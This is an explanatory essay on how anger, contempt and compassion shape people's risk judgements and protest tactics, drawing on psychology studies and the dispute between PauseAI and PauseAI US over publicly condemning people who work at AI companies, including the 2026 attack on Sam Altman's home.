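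Some of the original results were barely statistically significant, even on a lenient test. *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments* (Lu, Efendic and Feldman, 2025) therefore repeated the first three experiments in one online survey of 780 Americans. In the table, a positive number means that angrier people were more optimistic or more willing to gamble. The last column holds fear and happiness constant.

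| What people judged | Simple correlation with anger | Coefficient for anger, with fear and happiness held constant |
|---|---|---|
| All future events | −.15 | 0.22 |
| Ambiguous events | −.05, not significant | 0.51 |
| Good events | .06, not significant | 0.68 |
| Bad events | −.28 | −0.20 |
| The disease gamble | .10 | 0.42 |

The two columns differ because angry people in the survey also tended to be fearful and unhappy. Before adjusting for those emotions, angry people were slightly less optimistic than others. Anger was associated with optimism only after Lu and colleagues adjusted for fear and unhappiness. A campaigner who is angry, frightened and unhappy may therefore not be optimistic.

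The row for bad events matters most for catastrophic risk. In every analysis, angrier people thought bad events were *more* likely to happen to them. But these were events in people's own lives, and someone may judge the risk of a heart attack quite differently from the risk of a pandemic.

Lerner, Gonzalez and colleagues (2003) found the opposite when they studied a public danger in *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism*. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, they surveyed a nationally representative sample of 973 Americans aged 13 to 88. Fear raised people's estimates of risk and made them plan more precautions, while anger lowered both. This was true of emotions people already felt and of those the researchers aroused. Women's estimates were more pessimistic than men's, and differences in emotion explained 60–80% of that gap.

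The angry people's lower estimates were closer to the truth, because both they and the frightened people greatly overestimated the danger of further attacks. If the public had been underestimating the danger, the same anger would have made their estimates less accurate. A campaigner who works on a neglected risk usually believes that most people underestimate it, so she has more reason to worry about this effect than an American in 2001 did.

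### When a willingness to gamble helps

People may also take more risks when they are angry. *Revisiting the Effects of Anger on Risk-Taking* (Ferrer, Maclay and colleagues, 2017) reports three experiments in which people pumped up balloons on a screen. Each pump earned money (five cents in the first experiment), but a balloon that burst earned nothing, and participants did not know the odds of a burst. Beforehand, some participants wrote about an incident that had made them angry and watched an infuriating film clip.

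In the first experiment, with 106 participants, angry people took more risks than sad or neutral ones. In the second, with 64, anger made no difference overall, but men and women responded differently to it. When the researchers pooled all three experiments, they found that anger increased risk-taking significantly more in men than in women, although the men felt no angrier than the women.

Angry men also earned more money than calm men or angry women, because most people play this game too cautiously. In the first experiment, a balloon was equally likely to burst on any pump from the first to the 64th. Someone who always planned to stop after 16 pumps would earn an average of 60 cents a balloon, compared with 80 cents for stopping after 32 and 60 cents for stopping after 48. Anger therefore raises earnings when it makes a cautious player pump more, but it would lower them if it had the same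 effect on a player who already stops after 32 pumps.

Campaigns differ in the same way. A charity that has sent polite letters for ten years might benefit from taking more risks. But suppose a group is deciding whether to film secretly inside a farm. Success would do 10 units of good, and getting caught would do 30 units of harm, because the group would lose its licence to inspect other farms. Filming is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 75%. If the real chance is 70%, filming would do 2 units of net harm on average. If anger leads the group's members to estimate 80%, they will expect 2 units of net good and go ahead.

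An angry campaigner can thus be right about how dangerous an industry is but too confident about her own plan. Ferrer and colleagues mention that anger's effects on risk might be especially strong when people are thinking about how to right a wrong, as campaigners often are.

### Anger about the matter in hand

The anger in the balloon experiments was unrelated to the balloons. Psychologists call this incidental anger, like the anger someone brings to a meeting after a row at home. Integral anger is about the matter under discussion, such as a campaigner's anger at a company while she reads its safety report.

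Incidental anger tends to worsen judgment. Bodenhausen, Sheppard and Kramer found in 1994 that people who were angry about something else relied more on stereotypes when judging whether a person had misbehaved. Integral anger may be better for thinking. The communication researcher Robin Nabi has argued, with some experimental support, that people who are angry about the subject of a message may read it more closely because they want to solve the problem and hope the message will help.

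However, an angry campaigner may read the company's report closely but unfairly, finding every error and overlooking the page showing that accidents have halved. The terrorism study is also a reason not to trust integral anger too much, because some of the anger it measured was about the attacks themselves and still changed people's estimates of the danger. A group could ask members to write down their estimates before they watch new footage, then ask anyone whose estimate has changed what they learned from the footage.

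Yeo and Ong found no significant link between anger and certainty, so anger may not change people's judgement by making them feel certain. It may still affect their judgement in other ways, such as by making them eager to act.

### Harms that nobody caused

Anger may influence which problems people choose to work on before they estimate any risks. Blaming someone is central to anger, so people are more likely to be angry about a massacre than about malaria, an earthquake or a parasite that kills wild animals.

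Richard Ngo, who later worked on AI safety, discussed this difference in a 2017 blog post, *Tolerance, Oppression and Effective Altruism*. He compared the persecution of the Rohingya in Myanmar with severe floods in India, Bangladesh and Nepal, both in the news at the time. He wrote that the floods affected roughly ten times as many people, but that the persecution aroused far more emotion and got more coverage. He also thought that the war in Congo, which killed far more civilians than the Rwandan genocide, was much less well known because it was harder to say who was doing what to whom.

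Ngo asked whether a harm is worse because an oppressor caused it. He imagined two children drowning in a pond, one knocked in by a falling branch and the other pushed in by an attacker, and a passer-by who could save only one. Ngo had no strong preference between them. But if the attacker were still holding the second child underwater, Ngo felt strongly that the passer-by should fight the attacker off first. Ngo's view of which child to save did not change when he supposed that the park manager had known the branch was unsafe and had pocketed the money for removing it.

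In the last version, the branch has knocked two children into the water and the attacker is holding another under, so the urge to stop the attacker conflicts with saving more lives. Ngo doesn't say what he would do, but he concludes that people should generally prioritize reducing suffering, whatever its cause.

He makes an exception for deterrence. He thinks it is worth spending disproportionately on enforcing the international norm against violating people's rights, because that norm restrains other would-be oppressors. Punishing those responsible for one massacre may prevent another, but natural disasters such as floods can't be deterred. Anger at culprits is therefore sometimes a rough guide to where action will do extra good.

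His evidence that people neglect harms without culprits is fairly weak. He cites 2007 research that found a food shortage must kill 57 times as many people as a flood to get the same news coverage. But as a reader pointed out under the post, this compares natural disasters with one another, not with oppression. Ngo also suspected that the figure reflected where food shortages happen. His remaining evidence is two pairs of examples, which he chose himself, and the general finding that people get angry when they blame someone.

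Ngo suggests making problems that have no culprit more emotionally compelling. Campaigners could portray a disease as an enemy or describe neglect by powerful people as a form of oppression. He thinks effective altruists miss a strong source of motivation because they tend to blame everyone in general rather than particular people.

This could work for malaria when the new enemy is the parasite, but it is riskier when the new enemy is a person, who can be blamed unfairly. Suppose a charity tells its supporters that a health minister is letting children die of malaria. If she has refused a cheap supply of bed nets, she deserves the blame. If the finance ministry cut her budget in half, the charity has made its supporters angry with the person most likely to help. Before naming her, the charity should find out what she knew and what she could have done.

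### When compassion makes the same mistake

Compassion, unlike anger, doesn't need a culprit, but it fails to keep up as the number of victims rises. The psychologist Paul Slovic calls this "psychic numbing." Compassion can even shrink as the number grows. In experiments published in 2014, Daniel Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues found that people felt better about giving to one needy child than to two or more, and were more willing to donate.

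Anger and compassion can therefore lead someone to the same wrong answer. Suppose Priya has £20,000 to spend on reducing animal suffering. She could pay for the private prosecution of a farmer filmed beating a calf, which would protect the 40 calves on his farm. Or she could help release sterile flies in a forest where screwworm is spreading. Screwworm flies lay eggs in the wounds of living mammals, and the larvae eat the animal's flesh. The sterile flies would mate without producing young, which would spare 1,000 deer. The figures are invented, and Priya assumes that a deer with screwworm suffers at least as much as a beaten calf.

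Work against the screwworm fly would help 25 times as many animals as the prosecution, but her anger and her compassion both make her favour the prosecution. Her anger does so because the farmer is a culprit and the fly is not. Her compassion does so because she has watched one calf try to get away and has never seen any of the deer.

Deterrence could change the answer, as Ngo says, but the prosecution would need to protect another 960 calves by frightening other farmers. If the region has 10,000 other calves and farmers beat 2% of them, only 200 are at risk, so even perfect deterrence wouldn't be enough. If the case set a precedent for a whole country, it might protect enough calves.

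Priya can't correct her anger by adding compassion, because here both favour the calf. She needs the curiosity to look up how many animals each option would help. A campaign therefore can't rely on a balance of emotions to keep it on course, since emotions balance each other only when they favour different options.

### Anger, contempt and breaking the rules

A movement can choose the right problem and still use unacceptable tactics. Critics often fear that angry movements will turn violent, but some researchers think contempt is more dangerous than anger. People who feel contempt for a government don't expect it to improve, so they have less reason to persuade it or follow its rules.

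The best-known evidence comes from three studies that Nicole Tausch and colleagues published in 2011. They distinguished normative action, which stays within society's rules, from non-normative action, which breaks them. Bliuc, Hamilton and Muntele (2024), in *Diversity, dissent, and fragmentation in the #MeToo movement*, summarise the results:

- **Anger** predicted normative action, such as lawful protest, in two of the studies. Among Muslims in India, a perception of injustice predicted it instead.
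- **Contempt** predicted non-normative action among protesting German students and political violence among Muslims in India. Among Muslims in Britain, it predicted support for violence against military and civilian targets.

Contempt may also affect what a movement's supporters want. Bliuc and colleagues distinguish actions meant to change society from those meant to punish the people responsible, much as Nussbaum distinguishes looking forward from seeking payback. They expected #MeToo supporters who preferred social change to be angrier, and those who preferred retribution to be more contemptuous. Their surveys of 363 people in Australia and 135 in Romania suggested that different motives predict support for the two kinds of action, though people's reasons for joining were more complicated than the researchers had expected.

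Tausch later helped test the two emotions among climate activists. In the winter of 2024–25, Davies-Rommetveit, Douch and colleagues emailed 160,103 subscribers to Extinction Rebellion's British mailing list for *Emotional responses to state repression predict collective climate action intentions* (2026). The final sample was 1,375 people, less than 1% of those invited. Their median age was 63, and 13% said police had arrested them for their activism.

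The survey asked how people felt about the repression of climate protest, and how likely they were to join lawful actions, such as authorised marches, or rule-breaking ones, such as roadblocks. The table shows how strongly each emotion predicted these intentions after the researchers allowed for the other emotions, past activism, beliefs about success and experience of repression. A figure of 0 means no link.

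| Emotion about repression | Lawful action | Rule-breaking action |
|---|---|---|
| Anger or outrage | .17 | .09 |
| Contempt | .01, not significant | .12 |
| Fear | .01, not significant | −.10 |

These results partly support the earlier pattern, because contempt predicted only rule-breaking. But anger also predicted rule-breaking, almost as strongly. All the links were small. Adding the three emotions to the analysis explained only another two or three percentage points of the variation in people's intentions.

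The two emotions are also hard to tell apart in practice. The study's supplement gives a correlation of .62 between anger and contempt, so most of the angriest activists were fairly contemptuous too. When Davies-Rommetveit and colleagues left anger out of the analysis, contempt predicted lawful action as well. The separation in the table therefore depends on comparing people who are equally angry but differ in contempt. A campaign leader who makes her members angrier can't assume their contempt will stay the same.

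Experience of repression predicted rule-breaking intentions more strongly than any emotion did (.30). Police action may have made these activists more willing to break the law, or those who were already willing may have been more likely to be arrested. *Expecting* repression had no overall link with either kind of action. People who expected it were angrier and more contemptuous, which went with more rule-breaking, but they were also more afraid, which went with less.

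In the survey, activists who doubted that the movement could achieve its political aims were no more willing to break the rules than others, and those who thought their own participation mattered were more willing. These findings do not support the view of some researchers that people break the rules when they believe they have nothing to lose because lawful methods have failed.

The researchers surveyed everyone only once, so they can't tell whether contempt leads to rule-breaking. Someone who has already decided to block a road may describe the authorities as contemptible to justify it. The researchers also didn't ask about violence, so they can't tell whether contempt predicts it. A survey of this kind can't explain a single crime, such as the 2026 attack on the home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI.

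Breaking rules doesn't always cause harm. A roadblock may delay an ambulance, or it may delay only a few lorries and win a concession that ten years of letters had not. Contempt is more worrying because it removes a reason to stop. A group that is angry with a supermarket can say what the chain must do to end the campaign. If its members have stopped reading the chain's replies because they think it never changes, they may not notice an improvement. They could ask each other once a year what would persuade them that the chain had improved. If nobody can think of anything, the group has probably moved from anger to contempt.

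### What calm people get wrong

Angry people's mistakes count against anger only if calmer people would do better. In the survey by Lu and colleagues, happier people were more optimistic about every kind of event, including bad ones, while angrier people were more pessimistic about bad events. A cheerful official may therefore be more likely than an angry campaigner to assume that an accident won't happen. Fear might make the official more careful, but it can also lead people to overestimate a danger, as it did after September 11.

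People can also be calm because they benefit from a wrong or have grown used to it. Imagine a factory doctor, well paid by the owner, who has calmly approved the same dusty workshop every year for a decade. When a worker shouts that the dust is killing people, he replies that she is too emotional to judge. But he has a reason not to look closely, and she has been coughing for two years. Her anger may be the only thing that makes anyone measure the dust.

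Ngo's park manager may have been calm too when he pocketed the money for removing the branch. Calm people can do a great deal of harm without wanting to hurt anyone, and colleagues who would report violence may not think to check a pleasant man's accounts.

An air sample would show whether the worker is right about the dust, and the company should take one even if she has been rude. Her anger and the doctor's composure are not evidence either way. If the dust level is safe, she should be willing to look for another cause of her cough. If it is dangerous, the doctor should have to explain why he never tested the air.

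## The dispute over moral condemnation in AI safety campaigning

Campaigners who want to pause the development of advanced AI disagree about whether to condemn the people who build it. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, thinks people who join the leading AI companies are doing wrong and that others should tell them so in public. PauseAI, a separate organisation, prefers to criticise what people do without attacking their character, and in 2026 it publicly withdrew its endorsement of the leaders of PauseAI US. Both sides have good arguments, but nobody seems to have measured whether condemnation wins the movement more support than it loses.

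### The groups

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in the Netherlands in May 2023. Its first protest was outside a Microsoft lobbying office in Brussels (Goldman 2026, *Pause AI and Stop AI*) and drew only a handful of people (da Rui and Fournes, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*). By mid-2026, PauseAI had groups in more than 15 countries, though it had run on less than $600,000 since its founding. It wants a binding international treaty to pause work on the most advanced general-purpose AI until people know how to keep such systems safe and under control.

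PauseAI US wants a treaty too. Elmore, its founder, has a doctorate in evolutionary biology and used to work on wild animal welfare. PauseAI US expects to do the most good by moving the Overton window, the range of views that people consider acceptable in public, so that more moderate safety measures become possible. Alvaro Cuba, one of its three employees, says the group's top priority is getting volunteers to meet congressional staff in their home districts.

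Two former members of PauseAI founded Stop AI in 2024. It wants a permanent end to work on superintelligent AI, and its founders favoured civil disobedience, including breaking the law. Elmore told Goldman that she had kicked them out of PauseAI over this. One of them later went on hunger strike outside the headquarters of Anthropic, a leading AI company.

All three groups say they reject violence. PauseAI and PauseAI US also keep to lawful protest and lobbying, so they disagree almost entirely about what campaigners should say. This makes their dispute a cleaner test of condemnation than most disputes about radical protest, in which people argue about both tone and disruption.

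### Elmore's case for condemnation

Elmore spent ten years as an organiser in effective altruism and expected its members to support a campaign for a pause. Many went to work for AI companies instead, or stayed friendly with people who did. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, she accuses them of "complicity in the greatest risk of our time" and says they dismiss justified disapproval as bad manners. Her posts and interviews contain an argument with roughly five steps:

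1. Building superintelligent AI now could be disastrous for everyone. In an interview with Shapira, *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom "Enablers" Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, she put the chance of this at 50–60%.
2. Nobody should impose such a risk on the world. She compares AI development to a speeding train with no brakes, which people should stop before they discuss where it might go.
3. People who work for the companies help to impose the risk, even if they work on safety. Safety researchers often depend on the companies for access to the models they study, so they can't hold the companies to account.
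4. Joining one of these companies is therefore wrong.
5. Polite argument rarely persuades people who have already joined, because they have money, status and friendships at stake and help one another to rationalise their choice.

When the researcher Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic, he published a long explanation of his decision, in which he wrote that the technology such companies were building had a significant chance of destroying humanity's future. Elmore called him a sellout and told Shapira, "You don't get to be serious about safety and work at Anthropic."

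Some readers told Elmore that her tone was driving away people who might have helped her. She replied that they should want to find out whether grassroots campaigning works, however much she annoyed them. Audre Lorde gave a similar answer to the woman who asked her to speak less harshly. Elmore's reply also appeals to curiosity, although she told another reader that she already knew the movement's arguments and that they were wrong. A campaigner who asks opponents to reconsider is more convincing if she says what would change her own mind.

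Cuba defends Elmore on more modest grounds. In a comment on the post by da Rui and Fournes, he says that people who announce on Twitter that they are joining an AI company otherwise hear almost only praise. Someone considering a job might think harder if she expected a few people she respects to object. Cuba would extend the criticism to sales and design staff, because they could easily find work elsewhere.

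In 2023 the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller described what might happen if millions of people reacted as Elmore does. He argued that people treat harmful things as evil to limit their spread. If enough people lost their jobs to AI, felt betrayed by it or came to fear extinction, they might stigmatise AI researchers, their companies and their funders. Miller thought this moral backlash could slow AI down more than strict regulation or a formal moratorium.

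Stigma can work faster than a treaty because it needs no negotiators or inspectors. An engineer might turn down a job at an AI company because her parents would be ashamed of it. But a public that regarded AI researchers as evil might not distinguish between researchers who make models more powerful and those who test them for dangerous behaviour. Stigma would also have to spread to every country with a leading AI company, or the work could move to countries without it.

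### PauseAI's case for respect

PauseAI's *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* makes both a moral and a practical argument. PauseAI says it rejects personal attacks because they are unethical, not because they fail to serve its goals. Better evidence about what works would therefore not settle the dispute. Even if a study found that insults doubled donations, PauseAI would still have a reason not to use them. Srinivasan's defence of fitting anger likewise doesn't depend on whether the anger does any good.

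The practical argument against hostility is that a pause needs broad public support. At a PauseAI conference in Brussels, a member of the European Parliament said she agreed with the group's position but asked for more public backing. Da Rui and Fournes compare politicians to someone choosing a restaurant for a date. A packed restaurant is the safer choice because nobody will blame the person who picked it if the food is bad. PauseAI wants concern about AI to look similarly popular, and it thinks hostility would keep people from joining.

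Respect may also make it easier for people to leave the industry. Many of PauseAI's staff and volunteers used to work in computing and machine learning. Its chief executive, Fournes, did so for about ten years. PauseAI thinks that many people in the industry feel trapped in a race they can't stop. They may be more willing to talk to a campaigner who offers them a way out than to one who has called them evil.

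PauseAI is sometimes confrontational. Its stated values include being friendly and open to criticism, but also refusing to sugarcoat its message. In June 2025 its supporters protested outside Google DeepMind's London office because, according to PauseAI, the company had broken its safety commitments. Its British group also published an open letter, signed by 60 policymakers, to Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis. The company had not given the UK's AI Security Institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before release, but a couple of months after the letter, it gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro. The letter may have helped, but the timing alone doesn't show that it did.

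This is close to Nussbaum's Transition-Anger, which includes no wish for anyone to suffer. PauseAI's leaders also accept that a movement needs people who behave differently from them. Da Rui and Fournes use a model by the activist Bill Moyer, in which successful movements have four roles:

| Role | What people in it do | Who fills it in AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Citizen | Make concern about the problem seem normal | Science communicators and respected experts |
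| Change agent | Organise the public | PauseAI |
| Reformer | Draft policy and brief politicians | Policy organisations |
| Rebel | Force the issue onto the agenda through defiance | Groups that draw on general anti-AI feeling |

Moyer thought that movements tend to stall when one role is missing or crowds out the others. On this view, PauseAI could welcome angry activists as part of the wider movement without wanting them to speak in its name. But Da Rui and Fournes say PauseAI won't ally with anyone it expects to encourage violence.

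### The disendorsement

In mid-2026, Da Rui and Fournes told readers that PauseAI US was a separate organisation with different leaders and a different approach. By early September, PauseAI had announced that it "officially disendorses current PauseAI US leadership". It explained, "We endorse pointing out harmful actions. But we condemn attacks on people's character." It added that such attacks conflict with its commitment to nonviolence, and that a healthy movement can't rely on shaming and personal drama. It still hoped to work with supporters in the United States.

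PauseAI could hardly treat Elmore's posts as private opinions, because she had written that her tweets "do represent the worldview PauseAI US is trying to evince".

Many people in AI safety agreed that the two organisations should separate. But even some who disliked Elmore's style rejected PauseAI's reasoning. They thought it absurd to treat criticism of someone's character as a kind of violence, because people can't cooperate ethically without judging whom to trust. Suppose an executive publicly made two safety promises and broke both. When he makes a third, listing his past actions isn't enough, because the public also needs to decide whether to believe him. If Elmore had judged some people unfairly, these critics said, PauseAI should have asked for fairer judgements instead of banning all judgements of character.

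One participant proposed a compromise in which organisations report conduct and individuals judge it. An organisation can verify that a company weakened its safety policy, but not why a manager approved the change. It also can't speak for thousands of members who may disagree about that manager. Many supporters will repeat whatever judgment it makes.

A campaign would probably lose little by following this rule. If PauseAI published a list of five broken promises with dates, most readers would draw their own conclusion about the people who made them. The rule is harder to apply when a founder is also her organisation's best-known voice, as Elmore is. She would have to stop presenting her tweets as the organisation's views, and journalists might still report them that way.

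### When condemnation is fair

Suppose Nina, a safety researcher, joins an AI company because she thinks her work will cut the chance of a catastrophe from 20% to 19.9%. A critic thinks she will help the company look responsible and avoid regulation, which will raise the chance to 20.2%. If the critic is right, Nina is doing serious harm, but she may have made an honest mistake in her estimate.

Condemning her character requires a further claim, that she knows she is doing harm or has avoided finding out. Elmore often makes this claim when she says that money, status and friendship have captured people. It may be true of many of them. Vinding's John talked himself into a more prestigious project in this way, and a large salary gives a person more reason to do so. But a stranger can't tell from her job title whether the claim is true of her.

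A critic could get better evidence by asking Nina to say publicly what would make her resign. One commenter who otherwise liked Elmore's message thought working for an AI company can be reasonable if someone has made a detailed public commitment of this kind. If the company then crossed Nina's line and she stayed, her critics would know something about her character that they had only guessed before.

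Condemning a whole community is harder to justify. In a survey of Effective Altruism Forum users, 13% wanted nobody ever to build artificial general intelligence, 26% wanted some kind of pause now, and 21% wanted a pause after a particular event or threshold. Only 5% wanted to speed AI up. When Elmore dismissed the community as part of the enemy, one reader replied that they had given $30,000 to PauseAI, partly because of her earlier essays. Her defenders answered that she meant people who stay friendly with the AI companies despite thinking those companies may kill everyone. That group is much narrower, and Elmore would have been fairer to the donor if she had named it in her post.

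### Whether people can redeem themselves

People at AI companies can end Elmore's condemnation by leaving. She has said that she won't be friends with anyone who works for a leading AI company, but that employees can always contact her for help leaving.

Her remarks about trials are harder to reconcile with that offer. Elmore has written that if people survive an AI disaster, those responsible could face something like the Nuremberg trials of Nazi leaders. She and Shapira also discussed what would follow if building superintelligence became a crime. Critics object that punishing people for acts that were legal at the time breaks a basic rule of justice. They add that opponents who expect punishment whatever they do have a reason to fight to the end.

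Other people in AI safety defend the call for trials. They argue that courts exist so that people don't resort to violence, and that laws against reckless endangerment might already cover what the companies are doing. On this view, asking for a trial means asking a judge to decide whether anyone deserves punishment.

The effect of threatened prosecution on an employee would depend on its terms. An engineer who has spent five years at a company would gain nothing by resigning if prosecutors planned to charge everyone who had ever worked there, but she would have a strong reason to leave if they promised leniency to people who left early and gave evidence.

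### Moving the debate and losing insiders

Shapira, who supports PauseAI US, disagrees with some of Elmore's judgements of people but credits her with moving the Overton window. A person who thinks AI researchers are behaving badly may find it easier to say so after hearing Elmore say something much harsher. The experiments on radical flanks give this idea some indirect support, because radical tactics made moderate groups slightly more popular. But those experiments didn't test insults, and one sceptic pointed out that abrasive condemnation doesn't seem to have worked very well for animal advocates.

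The contrast also works only if the public can tell the groups apart, which is difficult when one is called PauseAI and the other PauseAI US. Several people thought that no disclaimer could solve this and that one of the groups would have to change its name. One person suggested that Elmore start an organisation with a more combative name, where she could be as harsh as she liked without anyone confusing it with PauseAI.

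The main harm of condemnation may be that campaigners lose help from inside the companies. Safety researchers there can publish evidence that campaigners show to politicians, and experiments on employees suggest that anger can make insiders less willing to act. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) reports that campaigners gathered outside Downing Street in September 2026 to demand stronger controls on advanced AI, after an Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, warned of a greater than 10% chance of human extinction within a decade.

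Hubinger is also on Shapira's list of people Elmore has publicly quarrelled with. Elmore's supporters could say that a man who believes this and still works at Anthropic is the right person to confront. PauseAI's supporters could reply that his warning was useful to the protesters because he works there. Both could be right, and a campaigner could quote his warning in Parliament while also asking him why he stays.

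How much insiders matter depends on how a pause comes about. If governments impose one, the companies must obey whether or not their staff feel respected. Da Rui and Fournes accept that some companies and states are reckless and that only binding rules will stop them. But somebody has to convince governments first, and one commenter recalled that physicists who had worked on nuclear weapons later helped bring about nuclear bans and non-proliferation agreements.

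### The attack on Sam Altman's home

On 10 April 2026, someone attacked the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with an incendiary weapon. Police arrested a 20-year-old man. He allegedly also tried to break the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and threatened to burn the building.

The suspect had used public online forums belonging to two of the groups. According to PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), he had joined its public Discord server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. PauseAI says none contained an explicit call to violence, though its moderators warned him about one ambiguous message. It says he had no role in the organisation, took part in no campaigns and attended no events. It banned him from the server after the attack.

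Stop AI says that several months before the attack, he joined its public forum, introduced himself and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. He stopped using the forum after someone firmly told him that it would. Elmore told Goldman that PauseAI US organises its members on separate channels and had no reason to think he had much to do with the group.

All three groups condemned the attack, as did other people worried about AI. *You can't trust violence*, one such condemnation, argues that terrorism would discredit the movement and give governments an excuse to suppress dissent. Terrorism could also lead governments to treat AI as a national security issue, which would make public oversight and international cooperation much harder.

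People disagreed about what the attack showed. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, told Goldman that predictions of imminent extinction can radicalise young, anxious people even if nobody calls for violence. She said there had been warning signs, such as in November 2025, when OpenAI told staff to shelter in place after callers told police that a co-founder of Stop AI was threatening to murder people at OpenAI's offices. Stop AI says that it removed both its founders in 2025 and has always been nonviolent.

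Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against confusing groups that want regulation or a pause with those that want to destroy technology violently. He thought ignoring people's concerns could feed resentment, and that blaming violence on the mere existence of such groups would be wrong. PauseAI argues that peaceful movements make violence less likely, because without them desperate people would act alone with nobody urging restraint.

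One attack can't show whether a movement encourages more violence than it prevents. If a movement pushed two people towards violence and turned five others away from it, the public would hear only about the two. Neither the groups' accounts nor Goldman's report shows that anything the suspect read on either forum led to the attack.

The attack is also weak evidence about whether campaigners should condemn individuals. Weiss-Blatt's complaint was about predictions of extinction, and PauseAI makes those warnings too, even when it is polite to the people who build AI. A campaigner who believes the warning can't drop it just because it is frightening, but she can check that she isn't exaggerating it and give frightened people something peaceful to do.

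### Recruitment, money and public support

The movement has grown, but its growth is little evidence of which approach works better, because more capable AI and more news about it would probably have brought people onto the streets whatever tone campaigners used. Da Rui and Fournes report that about 200 people a month apply to volunteer with PauseAI. In February 2026 about 300 people marched in London, in what Da Rui and Fournes call the largest AI safety protest up to then, though PauseAI organised it with groups concerned about AI's present harms. In March protesters rallied outside Anthropic's San Francisco office. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* opens with that rally and argues that the movement needs a broader base.

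Comparing the two organisations' finances doesn't help much either. Elmore gave PauseAI US's projected annual budget as $440,000, while PauseAI had run on less than $200,000 a year on average, but PauseAI US may simply have had richer donors nearby. Gates (2026) says in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* that grassroots groups receive far too little funding compared with the rest of AI safety.

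Individual donors reacted to Elmore in opposite ways. One person who read her Twitter feed found much of it appealing and considered giving to PauseAI US. A man she had repeatedly criticised said he would never give it a dollar while she was there. In the replies to *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, one reader thought her antagonism attracts people disillusioned with effective altruism. Another asked whether her donors had found her through the angry posts or through earlier ones arguing for a pause.

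Votes on the Effective Altruism Forum are among the few numbers available. A reader noted that a post in which Elmore accused people of selling out and told them to wake up had a net score of only 3 from 60 votes, so almost as many people must have voted against it as for it. Two comments in which she expressed frustration with the movement's closeness to AI companies scored 51 and 39. Forum readers may therefore accept harsh criticism of companies more easily than criticism of themselves. However, the scores come from a handful of posts and from the community she was criticising.

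There is also anecdotal evidence in favour of PauseAI's approach. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* reports that attending a training event for activists made its writer more supportive, because the strategy and the commitment to nonviolence seemed more reasonable than expected. However, people who choose to attend such an event are probably sympathetic already.

Public opinion may matter more than any of this. According to *Feel powerless about AI risk?* (Wiblin, 2026), large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia already think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but the issue isn't yet very important to them. Both groups therefore need to make people care more about something they already believe. Condemnation might do that by giving people someone to be angry with, or it might make the subject look like a feud between insiders.

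PauseAI and PauseAI US could learn more by asking their own recruits. At 200 applications a month, PauseAI alone could ask 1,200 people in six months what they had read or seen before they applied. It would also need to ask people who had heard of the movement and stayed away, because people put off by the insults would not have applied.
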